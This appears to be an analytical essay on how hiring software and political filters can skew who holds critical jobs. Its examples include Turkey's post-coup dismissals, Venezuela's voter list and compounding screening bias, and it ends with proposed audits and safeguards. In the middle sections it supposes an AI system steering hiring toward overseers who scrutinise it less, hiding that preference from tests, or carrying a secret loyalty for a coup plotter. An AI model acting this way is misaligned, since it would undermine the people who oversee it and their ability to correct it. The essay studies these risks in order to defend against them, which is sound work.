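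Stockholm Center for Freedom's *New report sheds light on algorithm used to persecute alleged members* reports that, according to Statewatch, more than 13,000 military personnel in Turkey lost their jobs on the basis of a spreadsheet program. Statewatch's study, *Algorithmic persecution in Turkey's post-coup crackdown*, relies mainly on interviews with ten former members of the armed forces, so it can't show how many of the 13,000 the authorities would have dismissed without the program. People chose the criteria and wanted the dismissals, and the spreadsheet let them apply one man's list of suspicious traits to hundreds of thousands of people.

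In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela circulated a list of several million voters who had petitioned to remove him from office. Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2011), in *The Price of Political Opposition*, measured the effect of this political filter by matching the list to household surveys. They found that the earnings of people identified as opponents fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. These are averages over everyone on the list, including people who never wanted a government job, so the effect on applicants for sensitive posts could have been much larger.

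Recent reports from the United States are less conclusive. Fortune's *Musk's DOGE reportedly deploys AI to monitor federal workers for anti-Trump sentiment* (2025) relays a Reuters report, based on two unnamed sources, that DOGE, the government's cost-cutting team, was using AI to monitor workers' communications. DOGE did not respond to Fortune. Axios' *Critics warn of loyalty test in new White House hiring guidelines* (2025) reports that, two months later, critics described new federal job application questions about the president's priorities as a loyalty test. An official at OPM, the government's personnel agency, denied this.

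Nothing suggests that software scores the answers to those questions. But software is starting to play a part in federal hiring. CBS News describes a pilot in which AI agents interview candidates for Tech Force, a federal programme that recruits technologists, and send recordings and summaries to hiring managers. If someone told such an agent to give weight to political answers, it would do so in every interview.

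### An AI system with ends of its own

An AI system could steer staffing toward its own goals only if those goals persisted across thousands of separate decisions, it could tell which applicants would serve them, and it had enough control over hiring to select those applicants. Some systems already have that control. Mona, an AI agent, hired a café's baristas without a person choosing among the applicants.

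A screening model could steer hiring in a consistent direction even if it reads each CV in a separate run and remembers nothing of the last one, because every run uses the same trained model. If training had left it with a preference for managers who don't check AI systems closely, each run could act on that preference without communicating with the others.

The closest evidence is that language models tend to favour the use of AI. *BiasLab* (2026) had ten models assess claims that AI-assisted hiring is better, or worse, than human-only hiring at identifying top candidates. All ten favoured AI-assisted hiring. *BiasLab* notes that the models' behaviour alone doesn't show why. They may have learned this view from their training text or have some broader inclination towards AI.

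The results from Mao and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the preference is purposeful. GPT-4o marked down applicants who were sceptical of AI in most occupations, including cooking and fitness. A system seeking more freedom would gain a great deal from a trusting head of security but nothing from a trusting chef. A general tendency to favour upbeat language about AI explains the pattern better.

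Researchers could test for this by having a model choose between the same two applicants for posts that affect AI systems, such as auditing them, and for posts that don't. If the model favoured one applicant only for the posts that affect AI systems, that would be much more worrying than if it favoured that applicant for every post. It still wouldn't prove that the model was steering hiring on purpose, since it might have learned that auditors with strong opinions about AI are unusual. A model that recognised the test could also behave well until it was over.

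An AI company can refuse to let a model screen, schedule or rate the people who will test and monitor that model or its successors, a precaution that doesn't depend on detecting the model's motives. Employers already keep managers from appointing their own auditors for much the same reason.

### How a small preference adds up

Suppose 2,000 people apply for control-room posts at a large grid company over several years. Half belong to group A and half to group B, and the two groups are equally able. Software screens them in three stages, such as CV ranking, an online test and an automated interview. At each stage it passes 55% of the remaining applicants from A and 45% of those from B.

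| | Group A | Group B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| After CV ranking | 550 | 450 | 55% |
| After the test | 303 | 203 | 60% |
| After the interview, and hired | 166 | 91 | 65% |

The general formula for A's share after n stages is:

0.55ⁿ ÷ (0.55ⁿ + 0.45ⁿ)

Human review helps little if the reviewers usually follow the software. If they follow it 90% of the time and otherwise pass half of each group, the pass rates become 54.5% and 45.5%, and A's share of hires falls only from 65% to 63%.

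The existing staff change much more slowly. If a tenth of them leave each year, in proportion to the groups' numbers, and the company replaces them from the skewed hires, A's share of the workforce after t years is:

50% + 14.6% × (1 − 0.9ᵗ)

The share reaches 56% after five years, 60% after ten and 63% after twenty. A company that doubled its staff every year and lost nobody would reach 63% in three years. Slow turnover therefore protects a grid company far better than it does a fast-growing AI company.

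A preference of 55 to 45 would score 10 in the study by Mao and colleagues. GPT-4o scored 6 when choosing between different candidates, which would give A about 59% of hires after three stages if every stage had the same skew. This extrapolates from pairs of CVs to a whole hiring process, but it suggests that the example isn't wildly exaggerated.

Algorithmic monoculture could repeat the skew across the whole industry. Because the groups are equally able, no fall in performance would alert anybody.

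### Why it could matter who holds the posts

A workforce that is 56% one group becomes dangerous if the favoured group is less willing to refuse a bad order or challenge the software. Two arguments about AI and power explain why that willingness may matter.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that institutions serve people partly because they need them. People visibly influence a state or an economy by voting and buying. They also have less visible influence because a government needs them to pay taxes, run its offices, and serve as soldiers and police, who could refuse orders. The paper contrasts this with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

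If AI does the work instead, that dependence weakens. This can happen without any AI system seeking power. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to one that doesn't, and states face similar pressure from rivals. Kulveit and colleagues list hiring among the decisions that companies may increasingly hand to AI. They fear that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government, even if each AI system does what its operator asks.

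*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios, including this one, for leaving out the mechanisms that would bring them about. Staffing software is a mechanism specific enough for its effect to be calculated, and the calculated effect is slow. Biased selection also leaves people in the jobs. The main argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* is about replacing people, so biased selection would be at most a small part of the process it describes.

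*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines deliberate seizures of power. It argues that a would-be dictator has always needed many people to cooperate, and that their refusal can stop him. Advanced AI could remove that check by doing the work of soldiers and officials. The paper identifies three dangers: AI systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties that someone built in during development, and a small group having sole access to the most powerful systems.

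A hiring model secretly loyal to a plotter would be a modest application of this idea. The plotter would still need people, but the model would gradually select those less likely to refuse. Such a model would also make it harder to tell a person's scheme from an AI system's own ends, because anyone who later examined it would see it favouring certain people for no reason that its current operator had given it.

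### Objections

The most obvious objection is that jobs turn over slowly, and research on promotion supports it. In *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024) replicated a well-known simulation in which small biases in performance ratings leave few women at the top of an organisation. They found that this takes decades of ordinary promotion cycles and a constant bias. Software vendors update their models many times over such a period, and an update could weaken or reverse a bias.

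But bias in hiring spreads only as people leave, whereas bias in promotion can affect the same employees repeatedly. In the simulation, the cumulative effect of bias was larger when fewer people left. Steering also may not require a majority of posts. A handful may be enough to influence the security of an AI model, and one vacancy could matter more than 50 trainee places.

Licences are another obstacle. Certification as an air traffic controller can take up to six years, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. It would be very hard to fill a radar centre with unqualified favourites. But a licence exam only tests competence. If favoured candidates are as able as the others, they will pass at the same rate, and the exam won't correct an earlier skew in who was selected. Most AI company staff don't need a licence.

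Having several independent gates helps for a different reason. The fair stages don't correct a skew in another stage, but they stop it from compounding. If only one of the three stages in the example is skewed, A gets 55% of the posts instead of 65%.

The hardest objection to answer seems to be that anyone seeking influence has easier ways to get it. A head of government can appoint loyalists openly. An AI system that wanted less supervision might do better by persuading its current supervisor, or by doing so much of the work that no supervisor is needed. Hiring is also slow, and the people hired may not behave as predicted. One reply is that a slight skew in hiring is easier to hide than most of the alternatives, because each rejection looks ordinary. Another is that a skew can arise without anyone intending it, if employers use the same model for long enough.

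On present evidence, unintended skew is the most likely of the three risks, and deliberate misuse by people is the most serious. An AI system might also steer who holds critical jobs for its own ends, a possibility to guard against mainly in the few posts that oversee AI itself.

### Safeguards

An audit that examines one stage at a time can miss the skew in the example. Group B's pass rate at each stage is 82% of A's (45 ÷ 55), which satisfies the four-fifths test that US regulators use. Over all three stages, B's pass rate is 55% of A's (91 ÷ 166), which falls well short. The audit therefore has to follow applicants from application to offer, and do so separately for each position, because averages across positions can also hide a problem.

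This kind of audit also requires knowing who belongs to which group. Employers may record race and sex, but not whether applicants trust AI or would refuse an improper order. To test for bias on such traits, an auditor can use the method of Mao and colleagues and submit pairs of applications that differ in one respect. This reveals a skew whether or not anyone intended it, unless the software can recognise test applications. Test applications are harder to recognise if they are altered versions of real ones.

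To check its hiring software, a company can have recruiters assess a random sample of applications without seeing any scores. If the software's choices differ from theirs, the company has reason to investigate, though the recruiters may be the ones who are biased.

Comparing final hires takes too long. A company that hires ten trainees a year, five by each method, would need about 35 years to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 65% from one of 50%. Comparing results at the first stage is much quicker. Suppose 2,400 people apply, half from each group. Recruiters read a random 1,200 of the applications and pass half of each group, while the software screens the rest. If the software's pass rates for the two groups differ by 10 points, that gap is about two and a half standard errors from the recruiters' gap of zero, which would rarely happen by chance. At a minute per application,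 the recruiters would need 20 hours.

Using separate vendors for separate stages makes it less likely that every stage is biased in the same direction. It also means that a dishonest engineer at one vendor can influence only one stage. But two vendors may build their products on the same language model, and both products would then share its preferences. The company should ask which model each product uses and, if they share one, keep at least one stage free of it.

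Logs are the best protection against a person who changes the filter. A useful log records who changed a criterion, an instruction or a model version, and when and why they did it. It should be kept by someone the person making the change can't overrule. Goodling told Congress, "I didn't really keep that kind of file." The inspector general could establish what she had searched for largely because the search string survived in e-mails.

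US government policy now requires part of this. In the memo *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, OPM director Kupor (2026) urges agencies to adopt AI but tells them to keep each hiring action "documented and auditable". Where software reviews applicants' eligibility, agencies must check its accuracy on samples, especially for decisions that would remove someone from consideration. An official's signature alone doesn't count as independent review. If officials in practice approve the software's output without examining the underlying record, the agency must apply stricter risk controls. The memo doesn't require a human-only comparison group.

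A log helps only if someone outside can act on it. In early 2014 the FAA told air traffic control applicants that their existing applications and test scores were no longer valid under its new hiring procedures. It had added a biographical questionnaire, which it said was partly meant to make its workforce more diverse. Applicants sued for discrimination, and the FAA dropped the questionnaire for veterans and graduates of aviation colleges after complaints from Congress, according to AVweb's *ATC Applicants Get New Day In Court In FAA Discrimination Suit*. People could contest the change because they knew about it. The Turkish officers also knew about the FETÖ-Meter, but those interviewed for the Statewatch study did not trust the courts that would have heard their appeals.
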